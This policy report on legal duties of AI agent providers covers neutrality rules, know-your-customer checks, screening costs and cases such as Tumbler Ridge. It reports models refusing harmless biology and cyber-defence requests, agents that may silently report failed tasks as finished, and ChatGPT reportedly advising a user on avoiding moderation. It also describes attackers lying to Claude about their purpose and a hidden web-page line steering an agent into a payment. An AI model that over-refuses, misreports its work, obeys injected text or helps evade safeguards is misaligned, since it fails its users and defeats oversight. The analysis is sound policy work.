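Ramzanali and Rajan include exceptions in their neutrality law because it would be dangerous to force developers to keep serving criminals. A developer would not have to serve companies controlled by a foreign adversary or customers on federal sanctions and security lists. Developers could still comply in good faith with other laws, court orders and warrants. The last exception covers "malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity" and security incidents.

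That last exception is badly drafted. It lists protecting against fraud among the things the law would not *require* a developer to do. Read literally, it relieves developers of a duty to fight fraud but doesn't expressly permit them to refuse a fraudster. Ramzanali and Rajan clearly meant to permit refusal, since their explanation calls for exceptions covering unlawful activity and misuse that creates fraud or security risks. Even without the clause, few judges would call it unreasonable to cut off a proven fraudster.

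The exception for complying with other laws matters more for a know-your-customer duty. Suppose Congress passed both a neutrality law and a law requiring developers to verify their business customers. The invoice fraudster in case A applies for direct access to a model using another company's registration number. The developer checks the number, as it does for every applicant, and rejects him. The developer has obeyed both laws, because the neutrality law forbids unfair differences between customers and he failed a check that applied to all of them.

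The two duties would conflict only if the developer misused its checks. If it demanded registration papers only from start-ups that competed with its own coding agent, each check might look sensible, but the pattern would be discriminatory. A developer could also refuse all online pharmacies because some sell drugs illegally, much as banks have dropped whole trades to save on monitoring. The exception covers fraudulent or illegal activity, so a lawful pharmacy would have a good argument that the exception does not justify refusing a whole trade.

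Safety refusals are harder to reconcile with a duty not to discriminate when the use is lawful. Imagine that a developer lets a large bank use its model to search for security flaws in software but refuses a two-person security firm that wants to do the same. The small firm has broken no law and could claim discrimination. The developer would reply that it knows the bank and cannot tell whether the small firm would attack other people's systems. A regulator or judge would have to decide whether the two customers were similarly situated, possibly months after the refusal. A developer that expected to lose might stop refusing customers or stop offering the feature to anyone. The sample law would be safer if it also protected refusals based on a written risk policy that the developer applied to its own products.

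### Use limits as protected speech

Developers could also argue that the First Amendment protects their right to refuse. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority wrote that a platform makes protected expressive choices when it selects and arranges other people's posts in a feed. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, reads the decision as a strong signal that the Constitution protects platforms' moderation choices.

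The argument would be strongest for a company that refuses to let its model write racist leaflets, and much weaker for one that refuses to sell a competitor access to a coding model. The majority in Moody noted that the lower courts had barely considered how the laws would affect other services, such as payment apps. Justice Barrett, concurring, doubted that a platform would always be expressing itself if it left moderation decisions to an AI tool. An agent provider could therefore have a constitutional right to refuse to write something and still have to obey a law about which customers it lets use its agent to buy printers.

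### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The most prominent dispute over a developer's use limits was between Anthropic and a government customer, the Defense Department (now also called the Department of War). Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still banned the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered that its AI contracts allow any lawful use. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this account from the later appeals court opinion.

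The government then went beyond ending its contract with Anthropic. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Hegseth designated the company a risk to the military's supply chain and told all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including business unrelated to the military.

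Anthropic sued in two courts over its designation as a supply chain risk because the government had relied on two different laws, and the courts disagreed. In August 2026 the California judge called the evidence for the government's actions "slim". *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she found the designation to be unlawful retaliation. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation made under the other law by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority as saying that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work the department considered authorised. The Pentagon can therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work.

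Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thought on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear the case because it had overturned similar pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. On the other side, Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the conservative America First Policy Institute, objects that the California judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

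Neither case was about a duty to serve. The neutrality proposal would probably not have helped the department, because Anthropic was already giving it looser terms than it gave other customers. Traditional common carriage would have helped it more. A carrier lets customers send messages of their own choosing, so a developer with that status could hardly ban a lawful use because it disapproved of it. Full carrier status might also end safety limits that apply to every customer, which neutrality rules allow.

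### Amazon's closed door

Agent providers can also be refused access themselves when their agents visit other companies' websites. The Ninth Circuit lifted a ban on Perplexity's shopping assistant visiting Amazon after finding that the customer was the one accessing Amazon's computers, so the assistant can still visit the site.

The Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026) also gives practical reasons. Amazon's reading of the law could have made customers criminals for using the assistant. Its evidence of harm was weak, consisting largely of claims that the assistant might miss the best price or delivery option, and of security risks that, according to Perplexity, Amazon's own expert could not fully reproduce. The judges thought a ban would "impair consumer choice".

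They did not give agents a right to enter. A footnote states that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with its customers. In the latest ruling, on 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's request to reinstate the ban, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The case has gone back to the trial court.

Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit about its servers. Amazon had started blocking Meta's Muse the evening before. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a message that an unauthorised agent was breaching the conditions of use they had accepted. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop,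 2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, and that it had first asked Meta to remove Amazon's shop from Muse.

A website can turn away only the agents it recognises. Browsers normally identify themselves to sites with a short label called a user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to use a string that revealed its agent, and Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself either. Amazon also says Muse appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says the agent cannot see passwords.

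Amazon also has commercial reasons for blocking the Muse shopping bot. *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Amazon earns $68.6 billion from advertising, which an agent could bypass. The companies are negotiating over search results and advertising, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wants a "fair exchange of value". Requiring agents to identify themselves would resolve the transparency complaint but not the lost advertising revenue, and it would make agents easier to block unless sites also had a duty to admit them.

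### Senator Warner's draft

The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner released as a discussion draft on 29 June 2026, would combine the two duties. As Goodman describes it, the bill would require online platforms with at least 50 million American customers to maintain an interface for outside agents and admit them on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms. An Amazon customer, for example, could send an agent of her choice. Goodman compares this to the FCC's 1968 Carterfone decision, which required the telephone monopoly to let customers attach other companies' devices to its network.

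In return, the provider would have to register its agent with the Federal Trade Commission before the agent could represent anyone. The user would have to expressly authorise the agent and set limits on what it may do, and could withdraw permission later. The provider would have to protect the user's data, keep real-time records of the agent's actions and show them to the user. The agent could not transfer its authority to another agent without permission.

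The draft also imposes a duty of loyalty. An agent could not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. The duty would also apply to platforms' own agents, so Amazon's Alexa would have to recommend the product that suited the customer even if another earned Amazon more. Independent organisations could certify agents, and a court would presume that a certified provider had complied unless someone proved otherwise.

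Goodman supports the aims but doubts that anyone can yet carry them out. No technology reliably records why an agent did something, and when several agents interact, it may be impossible to trace a bad result to one of them. A shopper may care about price, quality and ethics at once, so an agent's mistaken guess about her wishes can look just like disloyalty. Goodman also notes that the commission has become less independent of the president, which makes its power to register agents more sensitive. The European Union has struggled to enforce similar access rules against Apple and Meta.

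The duties could help the customer in case C, whose agent paid a stranger because of a hidden line on a web page. The payment went against his directions, and the records would show where the money went. The duties would do much less for third parties. The commission would learn from registration which company runs an agent, but not whether the person using it is honest, and an agent that sent 5,000 forged invoices for a fraudster would not breach its duty of loyalty to him.

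## What do agent services check now, and what would a know-your-customer duty add?

Agent providers in the United States have no general legal duty to find out who their customers are. The largest providers do some of what banks do. They publish rules, screen requests, close accounts and sometimes ask for identity documents, but they choose these checks themselves and can change them at any time.

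### Rules, screening and bans

The usage policies of OpenAI and Anthropic forbid fraud, so the man in case A, who had an agent email 5,000 forged invoices, would break his contract with his first instruction. The companies enforce their policies with software that flags suspicious requests, and employees review some of them. In August 2025 OpenAI said that conversations flagged for violent threats go to a small team, which can ban the user and may refer the case to the police if it sees an imminent threat of serious physical harm.

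Consumers can sign up for an agent service with little more than an email address or phone number, plus a payment card for a paid plan. Since April 2025, OpenAI has required some businesses to verify themselves with a person's government ID before they can use its more capable models through its API. This ties the account to a real person but doesn't show what the business plans to do.

Both companies also publish reports on misuse, though these cover only the cases they noticed and chose to disclose. In November 2025 Anthropic described hackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, using its coding agent against about 30 organisations. The hackers told the model they worked for a security firm testing its clients' defences. Anthropic banned the accounts, notified victims and contacted the authorities. The lie worked much like a false label on a box of chemicals, and a provider that checked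 customers' purposes could have asked for the firm's name and evidence of its clients' permission.

Anthropic was much stricter with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. In April 2026 it gave the model only to selected organisations, to help them secure software. In June it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Choosing customers one by one is practical only when there are few of them, and it favours organisations that the developer already knows.

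### What a provider may read and disclose

Federal privacy law does little to stop a provider from reading its customers' tasks. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 makes it a crime to break into stored messages but exempts access that the service itself authorises. The ban on random monitoring by telephone companies covers voice calls, so it doesn't protect written instructions to an agent. But providers do have to keep their privacy promises, because the FTC can treat a broken promise as deception.

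The Act is stricter about disclosure. A company that stores or processes messages for the public may not reveal their contents without a ground that the Act recognises, such as the customer's consent. In an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, the company may tell a government body, but it doesn't have to. The Act counts only American bodies as government bodies, so a provider would need a different ground to warn Canadian police.

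Whether the Act covers AI services at all is unsettled. On 3 December 2026 a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, found that OpenAI had not shown that it applies to ChatGPT, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). Another provider might argue the point better. The answer may depend on its terms of service, because the Act protects data processing only by companies that may not use the contents to provide other services. A provider that trains models on its customers' tasks would have trouble meeting that condition.

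Agents handle the communications of third parties who have not consented. An agent that manages a customer's inbox reads messages from other people, and one that phones a plumber may record the call. Federal law generally allows recording if one party to the conversation consents, but California and some other states require everyone's consent to record a confidential call.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

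On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old attacked the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Government of British Columbia (2026) reports that the attack killed eight people, five of them children aged 11 to 13, and wounded 27. The attacker then took her own life.

OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 after she described scenarios involving gun violence. Staff debated whether to tell the police, and the company decided not to. She later opened a second account. After the shooting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in a letter to a local newspaper for not alerting the police.

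Victims and their families began suing OpenAI in April. British Columbia also sued on 21 September, alleging that the company's leaders had rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police (Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). Its suit is the 38th such case in the same California court, according to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026). No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

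The central claim relies on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 decision in which California's highest court held that a psychotherapist may have to protect a person whom a patient threatens. OpenAI asked the court on 7 December to dismiss the cases, and denied having the duty of a therapist whose patient makes "a serious threat against a readily identifiable person". A therapist has a professional relationship with the patient and some training in judging danger, and in *Tarasoff* there was a particular woman to warn. The plaintiffs want a broader duty, under which a company would have to call the police even if it couldn't tell who the victims might be.

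They also claim that OpenAI aided and abetted the shooting. The Supreme Court's decision for Twitter makes that claim difficult to prove, although the decision interpreted a federal terrorism law and this claim is under California law. OpenAI says ChatGPT refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. But its staff had singled out her account, so OpenAI knew something more specific about her than Twitter was alleged to know about the Istanbul gunman. The magazine Mother Jones also reported that ChatGPT had advised her on avoiding OpenAI's moderation.

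Another claim is that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats, then did so carelessly. UPS's promise to look for cigarettes similarly became evidence against it. If the claim succeeds, a provider that reviews conversations and promises to report threats could be worse off than one that never reviews them. Congress removed that kind of penalty for websites after the Prodigy ruling. California raised a related issue in a lawsuit filed on 16 November 2026, after alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), the state accuses OpenAI of testing powerful models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and of misleading the public about safety.

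Knowing the customer would have helped with only part of this. A verified identity might have let OpenAI recognise her when she opened the second account, but OpenAI already had the information that worried its staff and lacked a rule about when to report. A user banned by one company can also go to another. According to OpenAI, the attacker complained about ChatGPT's newer updates and wrote that she would use another AI model, after which her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90%. AI companies could share a list of dangerous users, as card networks do for excluded merchants, but a list of users would be harder to justify because it would record people's private conversations and the people on it might have committed no crime.

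### Canada's reporting bill

The Government of British Columbia asked the federal government for "clear reporting thresholds" that would apply to all AI companies. On 10 June 2026 the federal government introduced *Bill C-34*, on social media and chatbots, in the House of Commons of Canada. The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission, which would have to publish guidelines on when a company should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police about content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person.

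That threshold is lower than the imminent threat OpenAI described in 2025, so it would probably produce more reports. OpenAI has since told the government that it is strengthening its criteria for referrals, according to arcanistzed's *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*. The bill uses the word "should", and the clause doesn't itself oblige a company to call the police. But a chatbot would have to interrupt a user who expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and direct that user to a crisis service with a human available.

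The bill doesn't require companies to search for harmful content, though regulations could make them block uploads of child sexual abuse material. But the Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that unclear obligations, backed by penalties of up to 3% of global revenue, will push companies to monitor conversations and report more of them to the police. Banks respond to penalties similarly. Clear guidelines could reduce that pressure, but nobody has written them yet.

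The bill also leaves unclear which agents it would cover. It defines a chatbot as a conversational system that can simulate a sustained human-like relationship, and regulations would set the number of users at which the duties apply. A personal agent inside ChatGPT could fit that definition, but an agent that only tidies a company's cloud storage probably would not. The guidelines would not help the firms in case A, because forged invoices don't threaten anyone's life.

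The bill is not yet law. A House of Commons committee will consider amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026).

### What a legal duty could contain

A broader duty for agent providers could borrow from the rules for banks and telephone companies. The fraudster in case A shows what each part might add.

The provider would first identify him. It could collect a name, an address and a business registration number, and check them against official records. The accountant who only wants a printer might need just a payment card. Identification makes it harder for a banned customer to return, but a properly registered company would pass, as it would pass the telephone companies' checks.

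Next, the provider would tie each agent to a responsible person. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls this identity binding, which means confirming someone's legal identity and linking it to an agent or its actions, and compares it to a car's licence plate. The link need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it for legal action. A bookkeeper who received a forged invoice would then see that an accountable person stood behind the agent, and the police could find out who. The owner of the deleted files in case B could learn whose agent had deleted them.

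Linking a name to an agent is technically difficult because, as Chan and colleagues point out, people can strip identifying data from content and may be able to remove watermarks. Blycha and colleagues argue that current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. An employee may give the instruction, a manager may review the work, and their employer may own the account. A statute would probably have to name one of them as responsible by default, as vehicle registration does.

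The provider would then ask what the agent is for. If the fraudster says he sells office supplies, a reliance rule like the one for hazardous cargo would let the provider rely on his answer unless something contradicted it. Most customers would not have to prove anything, but riskier uses, such as security testing, would require documents.

After that, the provider would watch for changes. If a customer who expected to send 20 invoices a month suddenly sent 5,000, the provider would have a reason to look into it. It could notice the change without reading the invoices, so this kind of monitoring could work even for Meta's planned confidential version of Muse.

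Providers would have to report suspicious activity, and legislators would have to decide who receives the reports. Banks report to FinCEN, but agent providers have no equivalent. Reports could go to the police if the duty covered only threats to life, but a duty that covered fraud would need an office able to read a great many reports. Legislators would also have to decide whether providers may tell customers about the reports. Banks may not, and Canada's bill would forbid social media companies to mention police reports when they notify users about flagged content. Chan and colleagues would also let the people and agents who deal with an agent report incidents, so the 5,000 firms could warn the provider themselves.

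Finally, the provider would keep records, which would be the most useful part of the duty in cases B and C. Logs could show that the software company never asked its agent to delete a client's files, or that the agent in case C made the payment after reading a hidden line on a web page. The logs would also record honest customers' affairs in detail, so the law would need to limit how long providers keep them and who may read them.

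None of these steps would have stopped the deletion in case B. Chan and colleagues also include infrastructure for undoing an agent's actions, which might have helped. It would be useful even if only one provider adopted it, whereas an agent's identity is useful only if other companies recognise it.

### Checking the cloud company's customers

Some proposals would put the duty on companies that rent out computing power. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, require their foreign resellers to do the same, and report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not issued a final rule when the administration changed in January 2025. President Trump then revoked the 2023 order on AI that was the basis for the reporting requirement. The customer checks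 rested on a 2021 order, but a proposed rule is not legally binding.

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued for a related scheme in 2023. They wanted cloud companies to check customers who rent enough computing power to train the most advanced models, and to warn the government about risky customers. Almost all customers need less than that, so the checks would not affect them. Egan and Heim saw the checks as more precise than broad export bans on chips.

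The same feature makes the scheme a poor fit for agents. Writing 5,000 invoices takes very little computing power, so the fraudster would stay far below the threshold. The cloud company would see only its own customer, the agent provider, and not the man giving the instructions. Checks on computing power may help governments learn who is building powerful models, but only the provider can check who is using an agent.

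### Know your agent

Payment firms also face the problem that the customer they have identified may not be the one making the payment. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has discussed "know your agent" checks, which would establish whose agent is making a payment and what it is allowed to do. The binding rules are older UK and EU laws on strong customer authentication, which require at least two of three kinds of proof: something the payer knows, something they have and something they are, such as a fingerprint. The payer must also know the amount and the recipient.

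These rules assume a person is present, but David Tilbury, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Agentic AI poses new challenges around online payments*, thinks agents can work within them. A customer could prove their identity once, and the agent could use a token from that approval for later payments. Customers can also list trusted recipients who can be paid without further authentication. In case C, the attacker's account would not have been on the list, so requiring the customer's approval for payments to anyone else could have prevented the theft.

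Card networks have built checks of their own, which companies adopt by contract. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, registers agents and gives them tokens to pay with. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which followed in October 2025, lets an agent sign its messages to a shop so the shop can tell it from an unknown bot. These schemes can confirm that a recognised agent is acting for a cardholder, which would partly address Amazon's complaint about agents that don't identify themselves. They don't show whether the agent has understood the cardholder correctly.

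They also don't settle who pays for a mistake. Tilbury said there was no guidance on liability when an agent orders too much or pays the wrong merchant, and that the loss could now fall among the merchant, the payment firm, the model developer and the business that deploys the agent. He wants their contracts to define when an agent is acting for the consumer and how the parties share losses. He also recommends a "kill-switch" to let a firm suspend an agent as soon as its behaviour looks risky.

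## What would inspection cost, and how many honest users would it stop?

A provider that looks for misuse has to pay for software and reviewers, and it will stop some honest customers. Because few users of an agent service are criminals, even an accurate screen can raise far more false alarms than true ones.

### Ten million tasks a day

This example uses invented numbers. A provider handles 10 million tasks a day, of which 1,000 are malicious, like the forged invoices in case A. Its screening software catches 90% of the malicious tasks and wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest ones. It therefore flags 900 malicious tasks and 49,995 honest ones, so fewer than two in every 100 flagged tasks are malicious.

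If an employee needs five minutes to review each flag, the reviews take about 4,240 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 530 people. At $30 an hour, that comes to about $127,000 a day, or 1.3 cents per task, so the provider could probably afford it. But an honest customer who gives her agent 20 tasks a day would have one held up about every ten days.

The provider could instead screen only the 200,000 riskiest tasks, chosen by signs such as a new account or a sudden jump in volume. Suppose these include 800 of the 1,000 malicious tasks.

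| | Screen every task | Screen the riskiest 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious tasks caught | 900 | 720 |
| Malicious tasks missed | 100 | 280 |
| Honest tasks flagged | 49,995 | 996 |
| Share of flags that are malicious | 1.8% | 42% |
| Review time per day | About 4,240 hours | 143 hours |

The narrower screen misses 200 malicious tasks that it doesn't inspect and another 80 that it inspects but doesn't flag. The full screen catches 180 more malicious tasks, but for each one it also flags 272 more honest tasks and adds about 23 hours of review. That isn't worth it to stop a fraudulent $380 toner invoice, but it could be to stop an attack on a hospital.

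The narrower screen probably looks better here than it would in practice. Honest tasks in a risky group resemble crimes more than ordinary tasks do, so the software would wrongly flag a larger share of them. At a 5% error rate, it would flag 9,960 honest tasks instead of 996. Criminals would also try to work out how the provider chooses its risky group so they could stay out of it.

### Why liable providers block too much

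In *Gatekeepers* (1986), Kraakman asked when the law should make a business liable for misconduct it did not commit but might have prevented. In *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?* (2002), Hamdani applied Kraakman's framework to internet providers. Such liability makes sense if the wrongdoers are hard to find or too poor to pay, and if the business can stop them cheaply. A provider can nearly always cut off a user, so Hamdani thinks the harder problem is telling lawful from unlawful use.

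Economists often favour strict liability for wrongdoers, because people who must pay for all the harm they cause will take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Hamdani argues that this reasoning fails for an intermediary, which bears the harm done by a bad customer but receives little of the benefit a good customer gets from the service. In April 2000 the band Metallica sued Yale University because students were copying music through Napster on its network. Yale immediately blocked Napster and escaped the lawsuit, but the students lost whatever value the service had for them.

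In another invented example, a task for an agent service is worth $5 to the customer and earns the provider 5 cents, but there is one chance in a thousand that it is a forged invoice for $380. A provider that must repay every victim expects to repay an average of 38 cents per task, so it refuses the task, even though an honest customer would have paid the extra 38 cents. Lawyers call it over-blocking when a business refuses lawful use to avoid liability.

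Competition could reduce the problem, since customers may leave a provider that refuses too much. Hamdani thinks this depends on the market. An auction site that takes a share of each sale loses money whenever it removes a lawful listing, so its interests are closer to those of its users than a university's interests are. Meta plans to take a share of Muse sales, so it would also lose something by wrongly blocking a purchase, though much less by wrongly blocking a letter.

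Immunity, by contrast, gives a provider little financial reason to protect strangers. Lichtman and Posner (2004), in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, questioned why internet providers were largely immune from liability for their part in spreading worms and viruses.

### More responsibility, more power

A business that is responsible for what its customers do gains power over them, because it has to watch them, question them and sometimes turn them away. Some courts have refused to impose liability for this reason. In the early 1900s, when officials wanted telephone and telegraph companies to cut off suspected bookmakers, one court replied that carriers "are not the censors of public or private morals". In Castaneda v. Olsher, California's highest court declined to hold a mobile-home park liable for renting to suspected gang members. The court feared that landlords would start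 refusing families because of their ethnicity, their teenage children or the way they dressed.

Cheaper technology can increase the pressure to inspect even if the law doesn't change. American employers have long had to take reasonable care when they hire. Until at least the late 1960s, courts thought nationwide criminal record checks cost too much to expect of them. The checks then became cheap, so an employer who skips them now risks looking careless, and people with old convictions find it harder to get work. If screening agent tasks also becomes cheap, a court might find a provider negligent for not doing it.

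*The New Gatekeepers*, an article on private firms as public enforcers, describes this kind of policing as a promising tool for regulators with few resources, but warns that a badly designed version gives firms "unaccountable authority". An agent provider would have broader power than a landlord, since one decision could stop a customer's email, shopping and payments at once.

### What the software costs

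Screening already takes far less computing than it used to. Anthropic reports that its newest classifiers, small AI systems that look for dangerous requests and answers, add about 1% to the computing needed to run its model, down from 23.7% for an earlier version. *Constitutional Classifiers++* attributes the saving to checking in two stages. A check that takes very little computing covers all traffic, and only suspicious exchanges go to a more demanding one. The United Nations University (UNU) puts the suspicious share at about 5.5%.

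The system refuses 0.05% of real traffic. At that rate, the provider in the first example would flag about 5,000 honest tasks a day instead of 49,995, and reviewing all its flags would take under 500 hours. Fraud may be harder to screen for than requests for help with a weapon, though, because a forged invoice looks like a real one.

Small error rates add up when an agent works in many steps. If a task needs 40 requests to the model and the screen wrongly stops 0.5% of them, about 18% of honest tasks will be blocked at least once. At 0.05%, the figure is about 2%. These figures assume that errors occur at random, but in practice they cluster around certain subjects, so most customers may never be blocked while others are blocked every day.

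### Biologists and cyber defenders

Biologists were among the honest users affected when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. To avoid helping anyone make a biological weapon, the company blocked the model from answering almost all biology queries and sent them to a weaker model instead. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. A new filter in August cut the number of queries sent to the weaker model by about 85%, though virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked.

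The effect on most customers was small. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes an early Anthropic figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no diversion.

Government pressure made the filters stricter. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, but it still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that the new filter flags harmless coding requests more often. The company had already set its filters to stop some requests that were probably harmless, as a margin for error.

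Customers can complain about a block only if they know about it. One Fable 5 safeguard, which limited help with developing advanced AI models, was originally invisible to users. After criticism, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguard visible. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the system.

Companies' models differ widely in what they refuse. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent 141 protein-design prompts to 19 models in May 2026, five times each. A third of the prompts concerned human proteins with no known security risk. The models refused 20% of these harmless requests overall, but individual rates ranged from 0% to 91.5%.

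Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33% of the harmless prompts, and its successor, Opus 4.7, refused 77%. Both refused every prompt in the most dangerous group, so the extra refusals did not make Opus 4.7 safer on this test. Grok 4.20 separated the groups best, refusing 3% of the harmless prompts and 82% of the most dangerous ones. The prompts came from one sensitive branch of biology, so these rates are weak evidence of how often models would refuse ordinary errands.

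Cyber defenders have a similar problem because they use the same words as attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the prompts. They refused 43.8% of requests for help making systems harder to attack, which is one of the defenders' main jobs.

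Explaining that they had permission did not help the students. The models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of the rest. People may mention permission more often when their request sounds alarming, but when the researchers removed the explanation from the refused prompts and tried again, the refusal rate for the group that had mentioned authorisation fell to 13.7%. There is some reason to distrust such explanations, since the hackers Anthropic caught in 2025 also said they were testing security for clients. A customer's claim in the conversation is weak evidence, so a provider that wants to rely on a stated purpose needs to check it some other way.

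Knowing the customer can reduce false alarms. Anthropic now runs a verification programme that gives life science professionals looser biology filters. According to its support page on blocked requests, it also uses "account trust signals" to avoid stopping legitimate users. A provider that lacks such information may have to block honest users. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not reliably check nationality right away, so it suspended both models for everyone, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July.

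### Accounts closed by mistake

A customer whose request is refused loses one task, but a customer who is banned can lose everything she has connected to her agent. Anthropic closed 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, *System Trust and Reporting*, 2026). The later total includes accounts closed for breaking the rules on which countries may use the service, so it is a poor measure of crime.

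For the six months in between, the campaign site No AI Lockout quotes Anthropic's figures of 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 successful appeals. The company reversed about one ban in 850, but fewer than 4% of banned users appealed. If the 3.3% success rate among appeals applied to every ban, about 47,000 would have been mistakes. That is only a rough guess. It could be too high because people with a good case are more likely to appeal, or too low because a reviewer can reject a good appeal.

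OpenAI also wrongly suspended some accounts for 2.8 hours in June 2026 (IsDown, *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts*, 2026). Individual errors can last longer. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter describes losing an account after pasting in the résumés of security specialists. The recruiter appealed and received a rejection that appeared to be a form letter. This is one user's own story, but it fits the finding that software confuses defenders with attackers.

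### Holding back

Screening can also have a chilling effect, in which lawful users give up an activity because they fear being watched, refused or punished. In the best-known study, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, which remained legal to read, fell sharply after June 2013, when newspapers revealed the extent of American internet surveillance.

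Evidence on AI services is thinner. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026) studied people who share an AI account. Some avoided certain topics or toned down their prompts because another user might read them, and some wrote more polished prompts to look competent. They worried about friends and relatives, though, and inspection by a provider's software might bother them less. In *I, Robot?* (2025), a person who speaks through an AI-powered device describes choosing words more carefully once the device stored them, even in casual talk at a bar.

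*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that some organisations that test AI models also withheld their confidential prompts because Anthropic required users of Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. A law firm or a hospital might likewise decide not to let an agent read its correspondence. None of these studies measures how many customers would decide not to give an agent a task because the provider might report them.

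### Small providers

Small firms could handle the reviewing. With the error rates from the first example, a provider with 10,000 tasks a day would have about one malicious task and 50 false alarms, which would take about four hours to review. Building the screen would be much harder for small firms, because a screen for 10,000 tasks costs nearly as much to build as one for 10 million. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before it launched Fable 5, and testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking its newest classifiers. Small banks spend a larger share of their budgets on compliance than big ones do.

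Most small providers would therefore rely on the model developer's filter. That saves money but leaves them unable to correct the filter's mistakes. A start-up whose agent designs medicines may know all its customers by name, and the filter could still block their work. Weidener and colleagues point out that in a chain of automated steps, one refusal can end the whole job. Campbell and colleagues worry that an agent could fail silently and report the task as finished, whereas a person would notice the refusal and rephrase the request.

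### Getting round the screen

Criminals can avoid a provider's checks by downloading an open model and running it without a provider. In tests by Weidener and colleagues, three open models (Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2) each refused only one of 75 attempts to get help with plainly harmful biology. Campbell and colleagues argue that strict filters can therefore favor attackers, who switch tools, over defenders, whose employers expect them to use approved products.

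This is already happening in cybercrime. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI agents, according to CyberScoop. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. Identity checks fail when access is resold, because the provider has verified the account holder but someone else is giving the instructions. The provider can still screen the task. With an open model the provider sees nothing, so email companies, banks and the intended victims have to stop the fraud.

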